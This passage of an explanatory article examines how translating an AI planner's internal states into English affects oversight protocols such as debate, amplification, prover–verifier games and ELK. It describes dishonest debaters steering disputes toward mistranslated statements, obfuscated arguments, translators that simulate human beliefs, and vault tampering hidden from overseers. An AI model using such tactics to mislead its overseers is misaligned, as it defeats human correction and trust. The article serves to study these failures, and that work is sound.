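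The method also made a model that answers questions about images more accurate. Its best version averaged 63.7% over six benchmarks, compared with 61.5% when the researchers trained the model only for correct answers. So readable latent steps need not make a model less accurate. On grade-school maths, however, a model that wrote out its reasoning in full still did much better than one that used latent steps, scoring 64.1% compared with 42.5%.

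The explanations were less impressive. GPT-4o rated, from 0 to 1, how well they agreed with the model's final answer, and the average was about 0.5 when the answer was right and about 0.26 when it was wrong. A low rating could warn a judge that something is wrong, but it also means the explanation is least informative about the answers that most need explaining. Even a highly rated explanation might not describe how the model reached its answer, because the model learned to reproduce the explanations in its training data.

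### Rewriting a solution for the judge

Kim and Lee use the word "translator" for a model that rewrites a finished solution. In their decoupled prover–verifier game, a solver first learns only to get maths problems right. A translator then learns to rewrite the solver's solution, given the problem, so that a smaller verifier can check it. A second translator has the role of Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover, but it is given the correct answer in advance so that it can avoid it. When the solver is wrong, the reward no longer favours the most convincing rewrites.

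| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Translator, rewriting the solver's solutions | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier training | 22.3% |

The translator therefore avoids almost all of the legibility tax. Kim and Lee also report 99.8% faithfulness, meaning that the translator's final answer matched the solver's on all but about two of 1,024 test problems. The steps leading to that answer may be completely different. If the solver had reached Carmen's 70 minutes through two errors that cancelled out, the translator could write the textbook solution and still count as faithful.

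That is acceptable for a prover–verifier game, but it would mislead a judge who wanted to know how the solver works. Kim and Lee observed that the rewritten solutions became shorter and more structured over the rounds, but they didn't have people check any of them. Their solver also writes in English, so the experiment provides little evidence about translating a system without language.

### What would count as a correct translation?

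These studies use four main tests. Suppose a translator for the grid planner produces the sentence "I am disconnecting line 14 to relieve line 12." Developers could apply any of the tests to it, but a sentence could pass each one and still mislead the engineer.

| What the test measures | Used by | Test for the grid planner | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listener's belief | Andreas and colleagues | Do engineers who read the sentence form a correct picture of the grid? | Line 12 is overloaded, but the planner has another reason |
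| Reconstruction | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Can a second model rebuild the planner's state from the sentence? | The sentence names the right lines and the wrong purpose |
| Causal effect | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, in their edits | If "line 12" becomes "line 9" and the state changes to match, does the planner relieve line 9 instead? | The planner may also have a second purpose that the sentence leaves out |
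| Matching answer | Kim and Lee | Does the planner actually disconnect line 14? | The whole justification |

The causal test is the most useful for judging a stated reason, because a wrong reason will often predict the wrong change in behaviour. It is also the most laborious, since each edit tests only one claim. A failed edit is hard to interpret. When Claude kept its rabbit rhyme despite the edit, the description may have been wrong, or the reconstructor may have produced a poor vector.

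Developers could use the reconstruction test to train the translator and save the edit test for claims on which a decision depends. They would have to keep the edit test out of training, or the translator might learn to pass it without becoming more truthful.

### Where would the first examples come from?

Most of these translators began as language models already trained on human text. An NLA's verbalizer is a copy of a model that can write, and the passages the model processes provide examples of states paired with sentences. Zhao and colleagues had a written explanation for every training problem. The grid planner, however, has never processed or produced a sentence. Developers could connect it to a separate language model, but that model would still need examples of what the planner's states mean.

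Shared surroundings can stand in for some translated examples. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Translation in Multi-Agent Communication*, trained pairs of agents to translate between human languages without any parallel text. One agent described a picture in its own language, and the other had to pick out that picture from a small set. An agent could then translate a foreign sentence by treating it as if it were a picture and describing it. For single words in six languages, the agents' first choice of translation was right 56.4% of the time, against 53.0% for the best method that only compared images.

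A power grid could serve the same role as the pictures did for Lee and colleagues' agents. A simulator can attach sentences such as "line 12 is at 94% of its limit" to millions of the planner's states, and engineers' logs would add more. But those agents also learned from captions that people had written in each language. Nobody has written captions for the planner's goals, because nobody knows what those goals are. A translator trained on the simulator's sentences might learn to describe the grid very well but be unable to describe what the planner is trying to do.

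Developers could create some of the missing examples by training copies of the planner to pursue chosen goals. One copy could be trained to avoid starting gas plants and another to protect a particular town's supply. The developers would then pair each copy's internal states with a sentence describing its goal. To test the translator, they would train more copies with different goals and see whether it could name them. Translators have recovered secret words from language models, which suggests that this is worth trying, although those translators had already learned the words.

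Even then, the planner may have concepts that nobody has named. A grandmaster could make sense of AlphaZero's detour with the bishop only after seeing the continuation. A translator that had to describe such an idea in a sentence might substitute the nearest familiar idea, as the translator in the driving game did, and the engineer could not tell from the sentence that anything was missing.

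## What does a lossy or biased translation do to each protocol?

Suppose developers have trained a translator for the grid planner, so that copies of the planner can debate, answer subquestions and justify their plans in English. The translator will sometimes be wrong. Developers can remove most random mistakes by translating each message several times, but repetition doesn't help if the translator cannot express a danger, or if it turns messages into what engineers already believe.

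### Two wrong messages in every hundred

Suppose the translator gets 2% of messages wrong and each mistake is independent. A debate of ten statements then has a 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, chance of being translated without error. Amplification needs far more messages. If a question is split into three subquestions, each of those is split into three more, and this continues for four levels, the tree has 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 subquestions. The translator has to translate each subquestion and its answer, which makes 240 messages.

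Developers could have several translators handle every message and go with the majority. With three translators, the majority is wrong only if at least two are wrong at once, which happens with probability 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.12%.

| Protocol | Messages | Free of error, one translation | Free of error, majority of three | Free of error, majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate of ten statements | 10 | 82% | 99% | 99.9% |
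| Prover–verifier game with a 20-step solution | 20 | 67% | 98% | 99.8% |
| Amplification tree with four levels | 240 | 0.8% | 75% | 98% |

Real translators would rarely make independent errors. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that shared weights, data and training may make AI systems' outputs more correlated than people's. If half of each translator's errors were shared by all three, a majority vote among them would leave the amplification tree free of error only 8% of the time.

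Many errors don't change the final answer, however. Suppose every answer in the tree is yes or no, the three subanswers at each step should agree, and the person takes the majority answer. One wrong subanswer then doesn't change the answer at that step, and the final answer is wrong only about 0.6% of the time, even though almost every tree contains a mistranslation. If the person needs all three subanswers to be yes, as in the contract review, a single error can reverse the result. A debate can also recover from a mistranslation if the debaters can see how the translator translated their statements and correct errors on the next turn.

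An average error rate is less reassuring when one side benefits from errors. If one statement in 16 concerns the planner's purposes, a translator that got 30% of those statements wrong and only 0.1% of all others would still have an overall error rate of about 2%. A dishonest debater could steer the dispute so that three of the ten statements concern purposes, and the chance of an error-free debate would fall from 82% to 34%. The debater doesn't need to plan this, because training reinforces whatever wins. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* predicts that when AI agents do safety research, optimisation will similarly leave the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

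A debater could also blame the translator for any statement that hurt its case. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, describe a related tactic, in which a dishonest debater makes an ambiguous statement and later picks whichever meaning is most convenient. Their remedy is cross-examination, in which the opponent can ask a copy of the debater, saved when it made the statement, what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debate went on to examine, so it can't tailor its answer. With a translator in between, the opponent would have to ask in several ways, since the questions and replies can be mistranslated too.

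In a prover–verifier game, a random translation error is more likely to spoil a correct solution than to repair a wrong one, because most changes to a valid argument break it. The usual result is that the verifier rejects a useful answer. But a sneaky prover can keep trying. If each wrong solution has a 1% chance of becoming convincing in translation, a prover that submits 100 of them has a 63% chance of at least one success. Developers can limit attempts during deployment, but training involves a great many.

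### A danger with no words for it

If both debaters depend on a translator that can't express a flaw, neither can point it out. The planner might distinguish overloaded lines that are cooling from those that are still heating up, while the translator calls both "overloaded". One debater argues that cooling lines are safe for ten minutes and that line 12 is cooling. Its opponent correctly objects that line 12 is heating up, but the engineer reads "line 12 is not overloaded, it is overloaded", and the opponent loses the debate.

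A judge doesn't always need to know what the words mean. Irving and colleagues imagine a judge checking an inference about functors without knowing what a functor is. The judge could still do this if a translator replaced "functor" with a made-up word, as long as the translator always used the same one. The check would fail if the translator merged two terms whose difference matters to the argument.

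The example also depends on one debater, Alice, being held to her claim that a particular lemma contains the *first* mistake in a proof thousands of pages long. That claim commits her to accepting everything before the lemma, so she can't reject one premise after another. With an unreliable translator, she could accept a premise and later say that the English version was not the one she had accepted.

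Irving and colleagues ask whether a debater could sneak in a statement that looks logical but hides a flaw. They also warn that a judge may be unable to understand some ideas at all. For example, a judge who doesn't know how to combine uncertain evidence can't tell whether a debater has combined it correctly. More advanced arguments may rely on methods that nobody knows yet, and a debater would first have to convince the judge that such a method is sound, which might be impossible. A perfect translator wouldn't solve this problem, because the judge would still lack the underlying idea.

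A debater can often get around a missing word by describing consequences. If the translator can express temperatures and times, the opponent can say that line 12 will be hotter at 18:10 than at 18:00, and the engineer can check a sensor. The debate fails only if the translator can't express anything that would expose the flaw. The MNIST debaters came close to this with some digits because they couldn't reveal blank pixels.

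If the opponent can't describe even the consequences, it could say that it has an objection it can't express. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater for admitting ignorance only if it successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. An engineer who accepted every inexpressible objection would never approve a plan, since a dishonest debater can make the same complaint, but rejecting them all would mean missing the real danger. On a power grid, it may be worth paying more for a plan that engineers understand whenever the two sides can't resolve such a complaint.

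In amplification, the translator can lose meaning in both directions. Suppose an engineer asks whether the hospital will have power, but the translator has no equivalent for "hospital", so the planner receives a question about the nearest substation. The answer may be correct for the substation even though the cable to the hospital is disconnected. The copies answering subquestions don't compete, so none has an incentive to point out the error. In a prover–verifier game, the verifier will probably reject a solution if the translation omits a step, but an omitted side effect is more dangerous because it leaves no visible gap.

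### A flaw that nobody can find

An honest debater can also lose when the language is adequate, if it knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the error. Barnes and Christiano ran debates on physics questions with human debaters and judges, and found that dishonest debaters could often build what they call obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments with a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

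The simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a very large number whose factors nobody knows. A quick test shows that the number is not prime. A dishonest debater can still argue that it has no prime factors by choosing some number X and claiming that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably say which one would be able to factor the number. The honest debater can say only that there is an error somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the quick test works.

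Barnes and Christiano think a judge might learn to distrust this particular argument, but they couldn't find a way to distinguish the ones about physics. They describe a general recipe for building them:

1. Choose a subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong.
2. Argue that the subclaim supports your answer.
3. Defend the subclaim in the same way.

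If the answer is wrong and the chances are independent, ten such subclaims will all be true only about one time in 1,000, although each looks reasonable on its own. Honest arguments can be just as long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano drew two of them as trees, and less than half of each tree already contained around 30 claims. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a final claim to favour the honest side, which they thought was probably too demanding.

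Translation is likely to make the problem worse. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can be justifiably confident in many answers that they couldn't defend in a reasonable time using steps a layperson could check. The experts' concepts make their own reasoning much shorter. A planner with unfamiliar concepts would be in the same position. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that a computation may be far too long to write out in a form a person could judge, even if it is quite short in a form an AI system could judge. Once a translator has expanded one short step into thousands of sentences, the planner may be no better than the engineer at finding the false one.

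These results make the PSPACE theorem much less useful in practice. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater has limited computing power, people can essentially trust only conclusions the debater could verify with its own resources. Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation, but it requires the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form people could judge.

### Probabilities instead of rebuttals

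*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the second debater's task. Alice, the prover, still breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each subclaim is to be true and doesn't have to find the false one.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives the probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into a few subclaims.
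3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims. If these imply a different probability for the original claim, and Alice predicted the direction of the change, she gains and Bob loses.
4. Alice chooses a subclaim where she thinks Bob is wrong, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 with that subclaim.
5. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and the protocol compares Bob's probability with the verdict.

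Suppose Bob gives a plan a 90% chance of being safe, but his probabilities for the subclaims imply only 60%. If Alice said 90% was too high, she gains an average of 0.3 times that round's stake. The stakes grow each round, so an honest Alice who catches Bob late in the debate can make up for her earlier losses.

In the RSA-2048 example, Alice might divide the possible factors into ten ranges and claim that none contains the smallest factor. If neither side knows which range contains it, Bob can give each a 10% chance. Alice then picks a range and says that 10% is too high. She gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing, and Bob has defeated the obfuscated argument without factoring the number.

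The honest prover's guarantee mainly assumes that Alice can answer every subquestion she raises and that her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subanswer is wrong with probability at most ε, the combined answer is wrong with probability at most ρε. If three subanswers all have to be yes, ρ is 3. If the three correct subanswers are the same and the majority decides, ρ is 1.5. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies support. Up to a sixth of all the studies could be badly flawed without changing which side has the majority. In this example, ρ is 4.

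An honest Bob needs neither assumption. He wins on average even when Alice's argument is unstable, so the protocol rejects some correct arguments to avoid accepting false ones. Stability also limits the damage from random translation errors, because an argument that still holds when there are small doubts about its subclaims also holds when there are occasional mistakes in them.

The theory leaves much for experiments to settle. The bound on Bob's computation grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but its procedure for constructing him needs the true answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem. The July 2026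 version corrects this.

Bob has to understand Alice's subclaims, but he replies with probabilities instead of rebuttals, so a system that could read but not write could play his part. Alice still has to write subclaims that imply something definite about the original claim, and a person has to understand the last subclaim.

Probabilities also let Bob express a doubt that he can't put into words. If he knows that line 12 is heating up, he can give "line 12 is safe" a probability of 20%, even if the translator has no word for the reason. This helps only until the engineer gives a verdict. If the engineer sees nothing wrong and says the line is safe, Alice is rewarded for having said 20% was too low. Over many debates, training would teach Bob to estimate what the engineer will say instead of whether the line is safe.

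### The diamond in the vault

A translator trained on human judgements is under the same pressure. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains the problem with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, where an AI system protects a diamond from thieves.

The system contains a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search program tries many series of actions and picks one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these actions are too complicated for anyone to follow. For example, one series might let a thief take the diamond while the camera keeps showing a picture of it. To predict that picture correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state, but the people watching the video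 see a safe diamond.

The developers therefore train a translator to read the internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They use situations simple enough for people to know the answer, including some with obvious tampering. Two very different translators would answer these training questions correctly. Christiano, Cotra and Xu call them the direct translator, which reports what the predictor's state represents, and the human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions.

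| What happens | Appears in training? | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Yes | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it after crudely covering the lens | Yes | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect false picture | No | Yes, wrongly | No | Yes, wrongly |

Let z be the predictor's state and v(z) the video and actions that a person sees. The direct translator computes τ(z), a translation of the state, while the human simulator computes h(v(z)), the person's conclusion. If τ(z) = h(v(z)) for every training example, neither makes any errors, so the training score can't favour either. If people mislabel 1% of the examples, the direct translator is marked wrong on that 1%, while the human simulator copies the mistakes and scores perfectly, so training favours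 the human simulator.

### Could training favour the honest translator?

In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano sees reason for hope because answering honestly may be natural for a system to learn. The system already has a model of the world, and there may be a simple way to translate from that model into language. A translator that learned this rule from easy questions would also apply it to hard ones. The same translation rule is also right in every case, whereas good decisions require different things in different situations.

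Christiano also gives two reasons why this might fail. If the training data contains predictable errors, training rewards a system for copying them. A system that already predicts people can also reuse that ability to work out which answers they will accept. The grid planner has never needed to predict people, which should favour honest translation. But developers would probably build its translator from a language model, which is trained mostly to predict what people write. That training makes the translator's English fluent, but it also makes human simulation easier.

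Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider many ways to make training favor the direct translator over the human simulator, and for each they look for a case in which the simulator would still do as well. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another proposal, to reward answers that vary more with the predictor's state.

| Proposal | Why it might favour honest translation | How a bad translator could still pass |
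|---|---|---|
| A person plans the tampering and labels the result | The planner of a trick knows about it even if observers miss it | It simulates a more careful observer who checks for every trick a person could devise |
| AI assistants teach the people who label the examples | Better-informed people recognise more tampering | The predictor may know things that would cost too much to teach |
| Penalise complicated translators | Simulating a person requires a whole model of how people think | Translating from a very large and unfamiliar model may be more complicated still |
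| Penalise translators that rely on late steps in the prediction | The predictor works out the theft before it works out the final video | If the thief fixes the camera first, the translator can tell early on what people will believe |
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's state | An honest answer depends on more than the video | It uses the state as a random seed to choose among stories that fit the video |

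The proposal most relevant to oversight protocols is to use AI assistants to inform human labellers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu assume that debate and amplification work perfectly and that the assistants honestly teach people as much as they can. Even then, learning something from data may take a system far less work than explaining it would. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second model might take far more compute to train. Debate and amplification could therefore make labellers much better informed and still leave some tampering that only the predictor can detect.

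These worst-case arguments show that a bad translator could pass, but not that training would usually produce one. In 2021 Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists for the worst case, and many researchers expected honest answers to generalise well enough in practice. Natural language autoencoders avoid some of the pressure to say what people already believe, because their descriptions aren't scored by whether people agree with them. But they still make false claims, which shows that training by reconstruction doesn't reliably select an honest translator either.

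### When everyone agrees with the engineer

In the earlier grid example, the planner's nightly plans make the grid harder to run by hand. If the engineers who labelled the translator's examples did not notice this, a translator that simulates them will leave the danger out, even if it has the words to describe it.

In a debate, the translation may turn the opponent's warning into a routine remark about switching times. The two competing systems then appear to agree that the grid is safe, and the engineer may become more confident of this than before the debate.

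In amplification, the same bias affects every subanswer on the subject, so the subanswers agree and a majority vote doesn't correct the mistake. The model then trains on the combined answer, so its next version may give the biased answer directly. Replacing the translator would then no longer remove the bias.

A prover–verifier game can resist bias on problems with known answers, because the verifier learns that some convincing translations are wrong. For the grid, engineers would have to supply the labels. If the engineers label a dangerous plan as safe, the game rewards the *helpful* prover for arguing for it, and the sneaky prover has no reason to attack it.

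*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats noise and systematic mistakes separately because sampling more human answers can correct for noise but not for systematic mistakes. To find systematic mistakes in a translator, developers would need cases where they know the truth and the usual judges don't, such as tampering that another team has planted in a simulated vault. Good results on these cases would still be weak evidence about tricks that no team could plan.

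### Letting debaters check the translation

Debaters could help with a lossy or biased translation if they could bypass the translator. Irving and colleagues propose that debaters share activations, which would make the two more like one agent competing against itself. If both run on the same weights, they represent things in the same way, and the opponent may be able to use the activations without any human language. Irving and colleagues write that sharing activations would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute".

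To refute the lie, the opponent still has to convince the judge. Suppose the translator reports that the planner is disconnecting line 14 to relieve line 12, and the opponent finds that the planner's state represents a different purpose. The opponent can dispute the translation by predicting that the planner would disconnect line 14 even if line 12 were carrying almost no load. The engineer can test this by lowering the load on line 12 in the simulator and watching what the planner does. This replaces the dispute about what a vector means with a leaf claim about a switching command, which the engineer can check without trusting the translator.

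This remedy works when the opponent understands the activations, the translator conveys the prediction accurately, and the disputed meaning makes a difference that the judge can observe. A translator is most likely to be accurate on simple predictions about lines, loads and times, because a simulator can supply examples. Developers could make these predictions safer still by giving debaters a fixed form for them, which would need no translator.

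The opponent also has to try to expose the lie, and a copy that shares the planner's aim may not. Developers also can't assume that activations will remain readable. Hubinger thinks it could be very difficult to build transparency tools that withstand a model trying to deceive them, and that even an overseer stronger than the model might fail if hiding deception is easier than finding it. Irving and colleagues would treat the activations as fixed inputs, so that training doesn't directly adjust one debater's activations to manipulate the other's behaviour. But training would still reward a debater for hiding its plans if it wins more often when its opponent can't read them.

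In the vault example, letting the debaters read each other's activations can help a technician recognize one kind of attack but may not help with another. If the plan freezes the camera's picture, an opponent that finds this in the activations can point to the command responsible, and the technician can look up what the command does. But Christiano, Cotra and Xu also imagine an attack that corrupts the camera's memory through a physical effect in its transistors that nobody understands, under conditions that look harmless. The opponent can find the attack in the activations and say that the picture will be false. The other debater says that the conditions are harmless, and everything the technician knows about transistors supports that answer. Unless the opponent can suggest a test that would reveal the effect, the technician has to choose between two translated claims about physics, and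 the debaters' access to each other's activations doesn't help the technician tell which is true.
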